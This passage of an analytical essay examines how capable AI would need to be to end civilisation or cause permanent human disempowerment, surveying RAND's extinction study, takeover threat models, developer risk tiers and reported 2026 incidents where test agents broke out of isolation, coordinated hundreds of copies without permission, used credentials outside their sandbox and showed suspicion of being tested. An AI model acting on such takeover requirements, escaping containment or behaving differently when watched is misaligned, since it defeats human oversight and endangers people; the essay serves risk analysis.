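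If people use AI to cause the catastrophe, they choose when to act. Most terrorist groups would not want to destroy the world, but Sotala notes that a few might. Those few would face the same choice between waiting for better odds and acting before someone stops them. They could also only use the systems they could get, so theirs might be barely capable enough even if companies already had much stronger ones.

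People could also lose control gradually, by handing one decision after another to AI systems. There may then be no attack and no single system responsible, and the overshoot would depend on which date we chose as the point of no return.

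## How capable would an AI have to be to end civilisation?

Nobody has measured how capable an AI would have to be to end civilisation. Published views range from computer viruses with a few superhuman skills to systems that could outdo all of human science. People who disagree often have different outcomes in mind. Some mean the death of every human, and others mean a permanent loss of control, which may take much less capability.

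### Killing everyone

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND tried to work out how an AI could kill every human being. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, describes their method in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and they tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They did not count a global catastrophe that left survivors.

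The team looked first at nuclear war, supposing that an AI could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads held by nine countries. Even so, people are too numerous and spread out for the explosions to reach everyone, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. The team expected a cataclysm with survivors who might rebuild the species.

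Disease was a more plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Leaving only 3,000 survivors from a population of 8.2 billion would take a death rate of 99.99996 per cent. The team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 per cent. The main obstacle was that some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they saw what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them too.

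The third threat was climate change. People could survive ordinary warming by moving towards the poles, but some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the plastic people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise their production without international monitors noticing.

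The RAND team could not rule out two routes to extinction, though both would be extremely difficult. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) reports that the team concluded AI was unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own at that time, but could cause great devastation if people gave it the aim, the access and the authority to make decisions.

According to Scientific American, an AI would need four things, and its attempt would fail if any of them were missing:

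1. an objective that leads it to cause extinction
2. control of the physical systems involved, such as missile launchers or chemical plants
3. the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it is doing
4. the ability to keep operating without people, because it would have to finish the job after society had collapsed.

Only the last two requirements are clearly capabilities. The first is a goal, and the second depends partly on what people have connected to computers. The fourth is especially demanding, because an AI that killed the workers who run its power stations would soon lose power. An AI might meet the other three requirements years before this one, and would then be far more persuasive than it needed to be, as in the earlier example of hacking and strategy.

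### Taking control

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, replied that RAND had tested ways of killing everyone, whereas the main fear is that AI will take control. Conquerors rarely need to kill a whole population. The Observatory's example was the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' 9 million people, or about 0.01 per cent, and led the country to surrender. An AI that had taken control could cause human extinction afterwards, by any means and over any length of time.

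The reply is right that the study tested a much harder task than it needed to. If permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe, an AI that could meet RAND's requirements would be past the existential level, but one that could not might be past it too.

The Rotterdam example makes control look easier than it is. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded them and could have bombed other cities, so the number of deaths in one raid is a poor measure of the military power Germany needed to force the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, whereas an AI would have to keep control permanently, against everyone who later tried to take it back.

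The Observatory also objected that RAND had considered only three methods, when an AI more capable than RAND's researchers might think of others. The objection is fair, but it can't help us locate the existential level, because nobody can estimate how much capability an unknown method would require.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction from two outcomes that leave people alive. One is irreversible collapse, after which the survivors can never restore a civilisation with a worthwhile future. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which people might be healthy and even prosperous but would have no influence over civilisation's direction and no realistic way to regain it. Each outcome needs its own argument. For example, evidence that AI could shut down a continent's electricity does not show that people would fail to recover.

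Disempowerment itself comes in several forms. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over what people do.
- **Incapacitation:** people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

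A population could lose political power while remaining comfortable and able to function. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he considers the case for expecting such AI speculative. A lasting loss of control may therefore require highly capable AI, though much less capable than extinction would require.

### Decisive and major advantages

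Writers on AI risk often ask when an AI would have a "decisive strategic advantage", a position strong enough for complete world domination. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may be much harder to achieve than destruction, because a ruler might also have to be safe from every future attack.

Sotala (2019), in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, therefore adds a lower bar, the "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. An AI that destroyed both civilisation and itself would have had a major advantage but never a decisive one. Sotala also wanted the term to cover an AI that acted too early and killed hundreds of millions of people rather than everyone. Such an AI might only have been trying to gain some independence or to stop a more powerful AI from taking over.

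The existential level lies between a major advantage and a decisive one. An AI with a decisive advantage could certainly cause an existential catastrophe, while an AI with a major advantage might cause only a disaster from which humanity recovers. Waiting for signs that an AI could rule the world is therefore too high a standard.

### Intelligence without power

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, doubts that an AI slightly more intelligent than a person would be anywhere near this range. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in America today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from the society around him, which fits Henrich's account of human success.

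The same applies to weapons. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about 100,000 people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. An AI somewhat better than von Neumann might save such a project a lot of work, but Grace sees no reason to expect it to outdo the whole project alone.

Intelligence does not reliably bring power within a society. Grace cites rough estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. An AI might also lack things that people have, such as legal rights, money, allies and a reputation for honesty. In some tasks, there may be little room to do better than people. Even a very capable AI might not forecast the weather much further ahead than people can, because the weather is chaotic.

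Grace mentions an exception for problems that don't get easier when more people work on them. If the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10, the first AI to solve a 10 has surpassed all of human society by being slightly better than the best mathematician. If a step towards a takeover were like this, such as finding a security flaw that every expert had missed, a small lead over individuals might be enough.

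In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that humans became powerful by developing technology, and that AI adds to the technology humans can use. On this view, people have a good deal of choice about how much power AI systems get, because they can limit a system's access, monitor it and keep the means to shut it down. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to adopt AI slowly wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

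AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes that last expectation. Its main example is the social network X's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after the company released an untested update in 2025. The company took the chatbot down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterwards. This shows that a company can be careless with a very widely used AI system, but it is weaker evidence about AI in power grids or weapons, where regulators are stricter and a failure would do far more harm.

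Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is also only partly reassuring, because a system that is good at hacking, persuasion or business could use those skills to gain power that nobody meant to give it. But they are right that skill alone does not determine the existential level. If one copy of a model were in a sealed test and another were in charge of a country's chemical plants, both would have the same skills, but only the second could do much harm straight away.

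### Hundreds of millions of copies

Grace compares one AI with a society, whereas Karnofsky compares a society of AIs with a society of people. The outcome he fears in Cold Takes is that AI systems disempower humans entirely and create a future with little connection to anything humans value, which would mean humans losing control but not necessarily going extinct.

His estimate that a developer could run several hundred million copies for a year rests on a simple calculation:

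number of copies = computation used in training ÷ (computation per second for one copy × seconds in a year)

Suppose that training a human-level AI takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. A year has about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, so the developer could run:

10^30 ÷ (10^14 × 3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 320 million copies

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If training took only 10^27 operations, the developer could run 320,000 copies. The more computation it takes to train a human-level AI, the more copies of it the developer can run when it arrives. The 2022 essay treats the difficulty of producing capability as a reason to expect a system that can barely end civilisation, but if the difficulty lies in the amount of computation needed for training, the developer could run an enormous number of copies of that system.

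In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, estimates fewer copies but a higher speed. He expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and that computing clusters will be large enough for this by about 2027. A million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking in a year as 10 million people. The copies might still have to wait for the physical world or for slower software.

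Grace agrees that the total amount of thinking matters. She thinks AI systems that together were slightly more capable than von Neumann could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. She also expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing recorded knowledge and working together. But their thinking contributes to a takeover only if they use it for that purpose, and most copies would be busy with customers' work. If 1 per cent of those 10 million workers' effort went into a takeover, it would equal the work of 100,000 people, about as many as worked on the Manhattan Project. However, the AI systems would have to work in secret and without the project's factories, uranium or government money.

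A workforce of AI copies may all run in a few data centres that people can switch off, and a trick that works on one copy will probably work on the rest. Karnofsky expects such AI systems to look for human allies and for somewhere to run their computers without interference. Their ability to end civilisation depends more on whether they could do this before anyone stopped them than on whether there are 3 million or 300 million copies.

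AlexMennen (2017), in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion*, argues that an AI might become able to take over the world before it became better than people at AI research. Such an AI would be only modestly more capable than people, so its attempt would be more likely to fail and people would be more likely to contain it. Several systems might also reach this point together, each with an advantage over humans but not over the others.

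AI's progress in programming since 2017 makes it look more likely that AI would master AI research first, as the uranium-pile commenter expected. But nobody has tested how good AI is at taking over the world, so the comparison is incomplete.

### One dangerous skill

Some researchers think that an AI could be less capable than people at most things and still end civilisation. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, avoid the idea of superintelligence and ask whether a technology is "prepotent". A prepotent AI meets two conditions:

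- Its effects on the Earth would be at least as great as humanity's effects so far, including those of farming and industry.
- No group of humans could stop or reverse those effects, even if they all agreed to try.

Any of three capabilities might make an AI prepotent. The first is technological autonomy, the ability to outperform the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. The second is the ability to copy itself and use up resources faster than people can intervene. The third is the ability to manipulate whole nations into giving up control of their resources.

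Critch and Krueger illustrate the second capability with a biological virus, which can kill a large animal without any intelligence, just by getting past its immune system. They illustrate the third with the Holocaust, which they attribute largely to one man's use of language at a time of political unrest.

Both examples show that enormous harm doesn't require general intelligence, but neither shows that the level of capability needed to end civilisation is low. Viruses had a very long time to evolve ways past immune systems, and Hitler had a political party, an army and millions of willing supporters. Technological autonomy is also a very high standard. Prepotence is best understood as a claim that the required capability may be narrow, though a narrow capability can still be far above what any human can do.

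The concept does help explain how loss of control could lead to extinction. Humans need oxygen, liquid water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, while machines can work on the seabed or on Mars. Critch and Krueger argue that an AI that kept changing the planet, and that nobody could stop, would probably make it uninhabitable for humans eventually unless somebody had taken great care to prevent that. The AI could therefore meet RAND's first requirement, an objective that leads it to cause extinction, without planning to kill anyone.

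Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* sorts several dozen possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and by who or what is responsible. It counts only extinction and the end of civilisation as catastrophes, yet its list begins with the narrow AI that existed when it was written. The dangers at that level include accidents in critical infrastructure and the use of AI in dangerous biotechnology. An AI slightly above human level might kill people to protect itself or to gain power. The paperclip maximiser appears only at the top of the scale, after an AI has taken over the world.

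One of the narrow systems they describe is a computer virus that is superhuman at finding security flaws and writing deceptive emails but understands little else. It could spread to many kinds of machine and use them to do physical harm. They accept that, when they wrote, few computer systems could harm people directly. The extinction scenario they imagine is an attack that reaches billions of sophisticated robots able to act largely on their own.

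No such population of robots exists, so the scenario doesn't describe what a narrow AI could do today. An attack on nuclear control systems wouldn't need robots, but RAND's findings suggest that some people would survive it. The more worrying possibility is that people would supply whatever a narrow AI lacked. A group that wanted to cause a catastrophe could provide the goal, the money and the laboratory, and would need the AI only for the expertise its members lacked.

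### Losing control without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without an attack or any AI planning it. Governments and markets serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI did most of this work better and more cheaply, these institutions would need people less, and people would lose much of their influence over them. A government that got its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as some governments with large oil revenues do today.

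These changes could reinforce one another. Companies that had replaced their staff could lobby for laws that suited automated businesses, making it harder for firms that still employed people to compete. A country that held back might fall behind its rivals. Each decision could seem sensible to the people who made it.

No single AI in this process has to be more capable than the person it replaces. But AI systems would have to be good enough and cheap enough to replace people in most important roles, which is far more than the narrow systems on Turchin and Denkenberger's list can do. Replacing people in those roles would still take much less capability than defeating the world's armies.

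*Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (Baum, 2024) describes how handing control to AI could become hard to reverse. People first let AI run the computers that control industry, infrastructure and the military because automation is very profitable. Eventually, nobody is effectively supervising the AI, and people can't remove it without causing widespread failures and suffering.

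Delegation does not by itself disempower people, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, because they may keep the right to make the final decision, have other systems they can switch to, and run institutions that can change the arrangement. The loss of power becomes permanent only when these safeguards no longer offer a realistic way to regain it. Countries might notice the danger and preserve the safeguards. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition puts countries that do so at a disadvantage, and that people with less influence are less able to insist on it.

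Large numbers of AI systems near human ability could therefore plausibly cause an existential loss of control, rather than immediate extinction, if they had access to money, infrastructure or human helpers. Grace's objections are convincing for a single copy without these advantages. To end civilisation, a narrow AI would need either dangerous hardware that doesn't yet exist or people to do the rest of the work.

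### What language models lacked in 2024

Baum tried to measure how far real systems were from the existential level. In 2024 he compared language models, of which GPT-4 was among the best, with seven characteristics that earlier writers had considered important for a takeover. Six are abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. The seventh is a dangerous goal. He expressed the risk as:

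risk of catastrophe = chance that the AI could take over × chance that it would, with catastrophic results

If the first chance were 10 per cent and the second 20 per cent, for example, the risk would be 2 per cent. Baum gave no figures but judged that the first chance was low, perhaps very low. He found that models showed promise in social manipulation and economic productivity, though he had reservations about both, and that they fell well short in the other four abilities.

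Baum's judgement on hacking is out of date. He saw models as tools for human hackers and thought they would need further abilities to carry out attacks on their own. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test that was supposed to keep them isolated.

The gap in self-improvement has narrowed a great deal. In 2024 people did almost all the leading research on language models, and Baum wrote that it would be much more worrying if the models did most of it. The models still don't do most of it, but Anthropic's own figures show AI doing a growing share of the work.

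Strategy is harder to assess. Baum considered it arguably the most important ability for a takeover, and cited models' failures at very basic planning, such as GPT-4's struggle to write sentences that still make sense with their words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. That evidence no longer describes the best models. In METR's tests, GPT-4 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person three and a half minutes. By spring 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could do the same on tasks of at least 16 hours. But these are mainly software tasks with no opponent, so the results show that models can follow long plans but are much weaker evidence of whether they could outmanoeuvre a government.

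Technology research has also changed, though unevenly. Baum described models that helped human scientists and sometimes invented false results. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs that a computer can check. Results are weaker in fields where problems are less clearly defined. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents questions from two unpublished research projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. Unlike a mathematical proof, a new weapon would also require materials, factories and tests.

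Two of Baum's four "well short" judgements, on hacking and self-improvement, would therefore need rewriting, and the other two need qualifying. This doesn't mean today's systems have passed the existential level. Baum warned that his characteristics might be neither necessary nor sufficient for a takeover, and his list leaves out how much access people give AI systems.

### What lowers and raises the level

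How capable an AI would have to be to end civilisation also depends on the state of the world. According to an EA Forum post, a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough to do so today. The required capability can also fall if civilisation becomes easier to destroy.

Yudkowsky half-jokingly proposed a "Moore's Law for Mad Science", under which the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by 20 points in 30 years. The law isn't based on data, but the concern it describes is real. As scientific knowledge accumulates and equipment becomes cheaper, a few people can do tasks that once required a team of experts.

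Bostrom gives a more careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (helpful) or grey (mixed in their effects). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear bomb had needed only glass, metal and electricity, rather than scarce uranium or plutonium. Governments could hardly have stopped everyone who wanted to make one.

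However, he sets the threshold for a devastated civilisation below existential catastrophe. The death of 15 per cent of the world's population would qualify, as would a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. Humanity could recover from either. A black ball would therefore certainly lower the dangerous level, but it would lower the existential level only if it also made recovery much less likely.

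Automation could lower the existential level even if no one invents a new weapon. RAND's second and fourth requirements, control of physical systems and the ability to carry on without people, become easier to meet as companies connect more factories, vehicles and power stations to AI and build robots that can maintain them. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the same kind of computer virus to do more damage the later it attacks, because there will be more dangerous hardware for it to infect.

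Other changes raise the level of capability an AI would need to end civilisation. Grace points out that an AI would be competing against people who have the latest AI tools themselves. An AI that made pictures in late 2022 would have been far faster than an artist from 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than an artist of its own time who used similar software. Similarly, defenders could use AI to find and fix security flaws before an attacker exploited them. Scientific American adds measures that don't depend on AI, such as reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most powerful greenhouse gases and watching more closely for new diseases.

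Defenders have some disadvantages. A hospital may take months to install a software fix that an AI wrote in minutes, and people still have to test and manufacture a vaccine after designing it. Grace expects AI agents to keep an advantage over people with tools in situations that change quickly, and an attack would probably be such a situation. Defenders also have to trust the AI systems they rely on, which could share the attacker's goals if they were copies of the same model.

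To illustrate how much these changes could matter, suppose the existential level is 30 points above today's best model on Epoch AI's index, and AI improves by 14 points a year. The 30-point distance and the amounts by which the level moves in the table are invented.

| What happens to the existential level | Time until AI reaches it |
|---|---|
| It falls by 7 points a year | 1.4 years |
| It stays where it is | 2.1 years |
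| It rises by 7 points a year | 4.3 years |
| It rises by 14 points a year | Never, while both trends continue |

Defences that improve half as fast as AI would double the time available before AI could end civilisation. They would have to improve at least as fast as AI to prevent this indefinitely.

### Crossing the level without a new model

Because the level of capability needed to end civilisation is falling, it could drop to that of a model people are already using. In the first row of the table, the distance shrinks by 21 points a year, 14 from better models and 7 from the falling level. Models improve in steps when developers release them, while the level falls continuously, so there is a 7 in 21, or one in three, chance that the crossing happens between two releases.

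If the existential level fell suddenly, several models could end up above it at once. Suppose it was far above every current model, and a new technology or a newly automated industry lowered it to 160 on Epoch's index. GPT-6 Astra (166), Claude Fable 5.1 (164) and Claude Fable 5 (162.5) would all be above it, as would every copy of them in every company that used them. The figure of 160 is arbitrary, but the leading models' scores are close enough together that the same thing could happen at many other levels.

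No single system is first in this case, so the 2022 essay's reasoning about the order of arrival doesn't apply. Critch and Krueger allow for such a change in their definitions. If an AI becomes prepotent while already in use, they count this as the deployment of a prepotent AI, because humanity loses control just as it would if someone had released a new one. A developer who checked models only before release would have no new model to check when this happened.

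A fall in the level of AI capability needed to end civilisation might be easier to undo than an advance in AI. If the level fell because a country connected its power stations and weapons to AI, the country could raise it again by disconnecting them, but it would have to do so before its hospitals and water supply depended on the same systems.

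## How far apart are the first dangerous capabilities and the existential level?

Nobody can measure the gap directly, because nobody knows where the existential level is. Engineers estimate the risk of a nuclear meltdown by breaking it down into smaller failures and giving each a probability. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found few comparable methods for catastrophic AI scenarios, partly because a general-purpose system can fail in ways that nobody listed in advance.

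If no AI has yet passed the existential level, the gap is at least as long as the time since the first dangerous capabilities appeared. As of December 2026, that time ranges from three months to 16 years, depending on what counts as dangerous.

### The flash crash

The 2022 essay's example of harm from simple AI matches the flash crash, the American stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. Share prices had been falling that day amid worries about Greek debt, and by 2:42 p.m. the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies was down 3.9 per cent. In the next five minutes it lost another 573 points, leaving it 9.16 per cent below the previous day's close. One share that had opened above $40 traded at a penny.

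The market recovered just as quickly. Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told the Senate that the Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half and ended the day down 3.20 per cent, and that the exchanges cancelled extreme trades in 326 securities (Schapiro, 2010, *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*). The SEC's official report, *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, calls both the decline and the recovery extraordinarily rapid.

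The programs involved were very simple. One large investor used a program to sell futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and passed them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume, so the first program sold faster. Prices steadied after the exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds.

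If the 2010 crash that briefly wiped out about a trillion dollars counts as serious large-scale harm, AI had reached the first dangerous level by that year. The gap between that level and the existential one is then at least 16 years. It is also very wide in capability, since the programs that caused the crash could only trade. They did so much damage because firms had given them control of large sums and they acted faster than people could.

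The 2010 flash crash is a weak basis for saying that AI has been dangerous since then. The exchanges could undo the worst trades, which is not possible with deaths. People also played a large part in the crash. American regulators later concluded that high-frequency traders had contributed to it without causing it, and prosecutors charged a British trader with manipulating the market that day. The crash does show that software can do far more damage than its capability would suggest.

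Under a much stricter definition of "dangerous", the gap might instead turn out to be small. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10 per cent of the world's population but humanity can still recover. As far as anyone knows, no AI could yet cause harm on that scale. An AI that could do so would already have many of the capabilities needed to end civilisation.

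### Risk tiers

AI developers' definitions fall between these two. Several developers have published risk tiers, which are levels of capability that require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's are called High and Critical. Under the rules it published in April 2025, a High model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model could open up new ones. The rules defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

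Anthropic's tiers for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2, which Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 explains in plain terms.

| Tier | What the model could do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology | Help someone with basic training to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws |
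| OpenAI, Critical in cyber | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets |
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | Do the work of the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons |

None of these tiers is the existential level. An attack that killed 8,200 people would meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it would kill only one in a million people worldwide. Each tier also describes skill in a single subject. A model that could break into any computer might still be unable to run a power station without people, which was one of RAND's requirements for extinction.

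CB-2 may come closest, since RAND found disease a more plausible route to extinction than nuclear war. But someone would still have to produce the new weapon and spread it to people who were hiding from it. AI could also pass the existential level without reaching any of these tiers. If people gradually lost control by handing over their jobs and decisions, the AI systems involved would not need any knowledge of weapons.

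The tiers are not very precise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the rules of 12 companies against 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Companies can also change the thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

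### When models reached the tiers

OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. It did so as a precaution, without firm evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step two months earlier with Claude Opus 4.

In cyber, OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in February 2026, again as a precaution. It named GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model on 1 September, about seven months later. At the recent pace, AI gains about 8 points on Epoch's index in that time. The true interval between the two levels could be shorter, because GPT-5.3-Codex may not have reached the High level when OpenAI began treating it as High.

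Biology has moved more slowly. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Two months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced one underlying model with two sets of safeguards. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* reports that Anthropic again judged that CB-2 had not been reached. The gap between Anthropic's first precautions and CB-2 is therefore at least 18 months.

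In a trial that Zvi quotes, Mythos 5.2 was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but still bad at judging which ideas were new or which technical details mattered. Experts used it on 16-hour research tasks, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished in that time without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 days for results produced with Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has so far scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

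The model saves experts a lot of time but cannot yet replace their judgement, and the CB-2 threshold is about replacing it. Zvi agrees that the model probably hasn't crossed that threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have shown that it had.

Zvi disagrees with Anthropic about a different threshold, the one for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as three. The estimate was for an internal model that Zvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2. If the speed-up keeps growing, developers will cross any remaining gap to the existential level in less time.

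These are the minimum gaps by December 2026, assuming that no existing system has passed the existential level:

| What counts as dangerous | Date reached | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to cause a brief market crash | May 2010 | 16 years |
| OpenAI's High in biology | July 2025 | 17 months |
| OpenAI's High in cyber | February 2026 | 10 months |
| OpenAI's Critical in cyber | September 2026 | 3 months |
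| Being able to cause a catastrophe for 10 per cent of humanity | Not reached, as far as anyone knows | None yet |

The short minimums do not show that the gap is small. Critical in cyber has a minimum of three months only because OpenAI announced it three months ago.

We can also express the minimum gap in terms of capability. GPT-5, which came out a month after OpenAI's first High model in biology, scores 150 on Epoch's index, and GPT-6 Astra scores 166. If Astra is still below the existential level, that level is at least 16 points above GPT-5.

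### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The attack began on 11 July, but OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

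At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. Malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. That month, the company also blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

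None of these events came close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, and nobody is known to have died. But they suggest that AI has passed the dangerous level in hacking, since agents that can break into companies by accident could do much more damage if someone directed them to. Anthropic had already warned in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) that without safeguards its model Fable 5 could be misused "to cause serious damage".

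People disagreed about what else the break-ins showed. In Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a critic complains that Anthropic told Congress in a letter that misconfigured tests had caused its incidents, and later retreated from that position. The company also raised its estimate of the risk of misaligned AI causing catastrophic harm, from "very low" to "low". METR questioned the methods of Anthropic's risk report but agreed that the risk was low.

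We can learn less from the break-ins about how far away the existential level is. The OpenAI agents ran on computers that OpenAI could switch off, controlled no weapons or factories, and were not trying to harm anyone. But hundreds of them worked together without permission, and Karnofsky's scenario of a takeover by many copies depends on that kind of cooperation. Someone who had expected cooperation to be the last obstacle should now think the gap is narrower.

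AI could commit fewer break-ins in future without becoming less capable. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 tasks inside a deliberately weakened enclosure. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the enclosure in 39 per cent of the tasks, while Mythos 5.2, which is better at hacking, did so in 3.1 per cent. Compared with earlier models, Mythos 5.2 also produced more output expressing suspicion that it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside tests.

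### Why survival is weak evidence

Civilisation has survived every dangerous model so far, which may seem to show that the gap is wide. A simple calculation shows how little this is worth. Suppose we consider two theories equally likely. If the gap is narrow, there was a 50 per cent chance that AI would have ended civilisation by now. If it is wide, the chance was 1 per cent. After we learn that civilisation has survived, the probability that the gap is wide becomes:

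0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 0.50) = 66%

That is a modest rise from 50 per cent, even though the narrow-gap theory in this example is extremely pessimistic. If the theory had implied only a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe so far, the result would be 52 per cent.

Even this may be too generous, because nobody would be left to record the other outcome. The same observation selection effect makes the history of life hard to interpret. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010, and argued that it leads people to underestimate the risk of disasters that would have killed them.

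A thought experiment by the philosopher John Leslie suggests that survivors can learn something from having survived. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he could still reasonably suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. By Leslie's reasoning, the 66 per cent figure holds, while on the strictest view of the anthropic shadow it stays at 50 per cent.

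Smaller disasters are more useful as evidence than civilisation-ending ones, because people survive to count them. If AI caused several disasters that killed thousands of people, and none came close to ending civilisation, that would be evidence of a wide gap between the first dangerous capabilities and the existential level. The break-ins of 2026 were too minor to provide much evidence.

### Can steady progress bring sudden danger?

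In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares tell the story of Sable, a fictional AI that gains the skills for a takeover with little warning. The philosopher William MacAskill and others objected that real AI has improved gradually. A 2026 essay defended the story by arguing that gradual progress can still bring sudden danger. According to the essay, what matters is whether an AI can outwit people, and the chance of outwitting an opponent follows an S-shaped curve, as test scores do, rising fastest when the two sides are about equal.

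The essay's best example is chess, with figures from Andy Jones of Anthropic. Chess programs improved by about 50 points a year on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer, and ten years later the same grandmaster would lose 90 per cent.

These figures do not fit together. If a player leads an opponent by d Elo points, the share of the points that player can expect to score, counting a draw as half, is:

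expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

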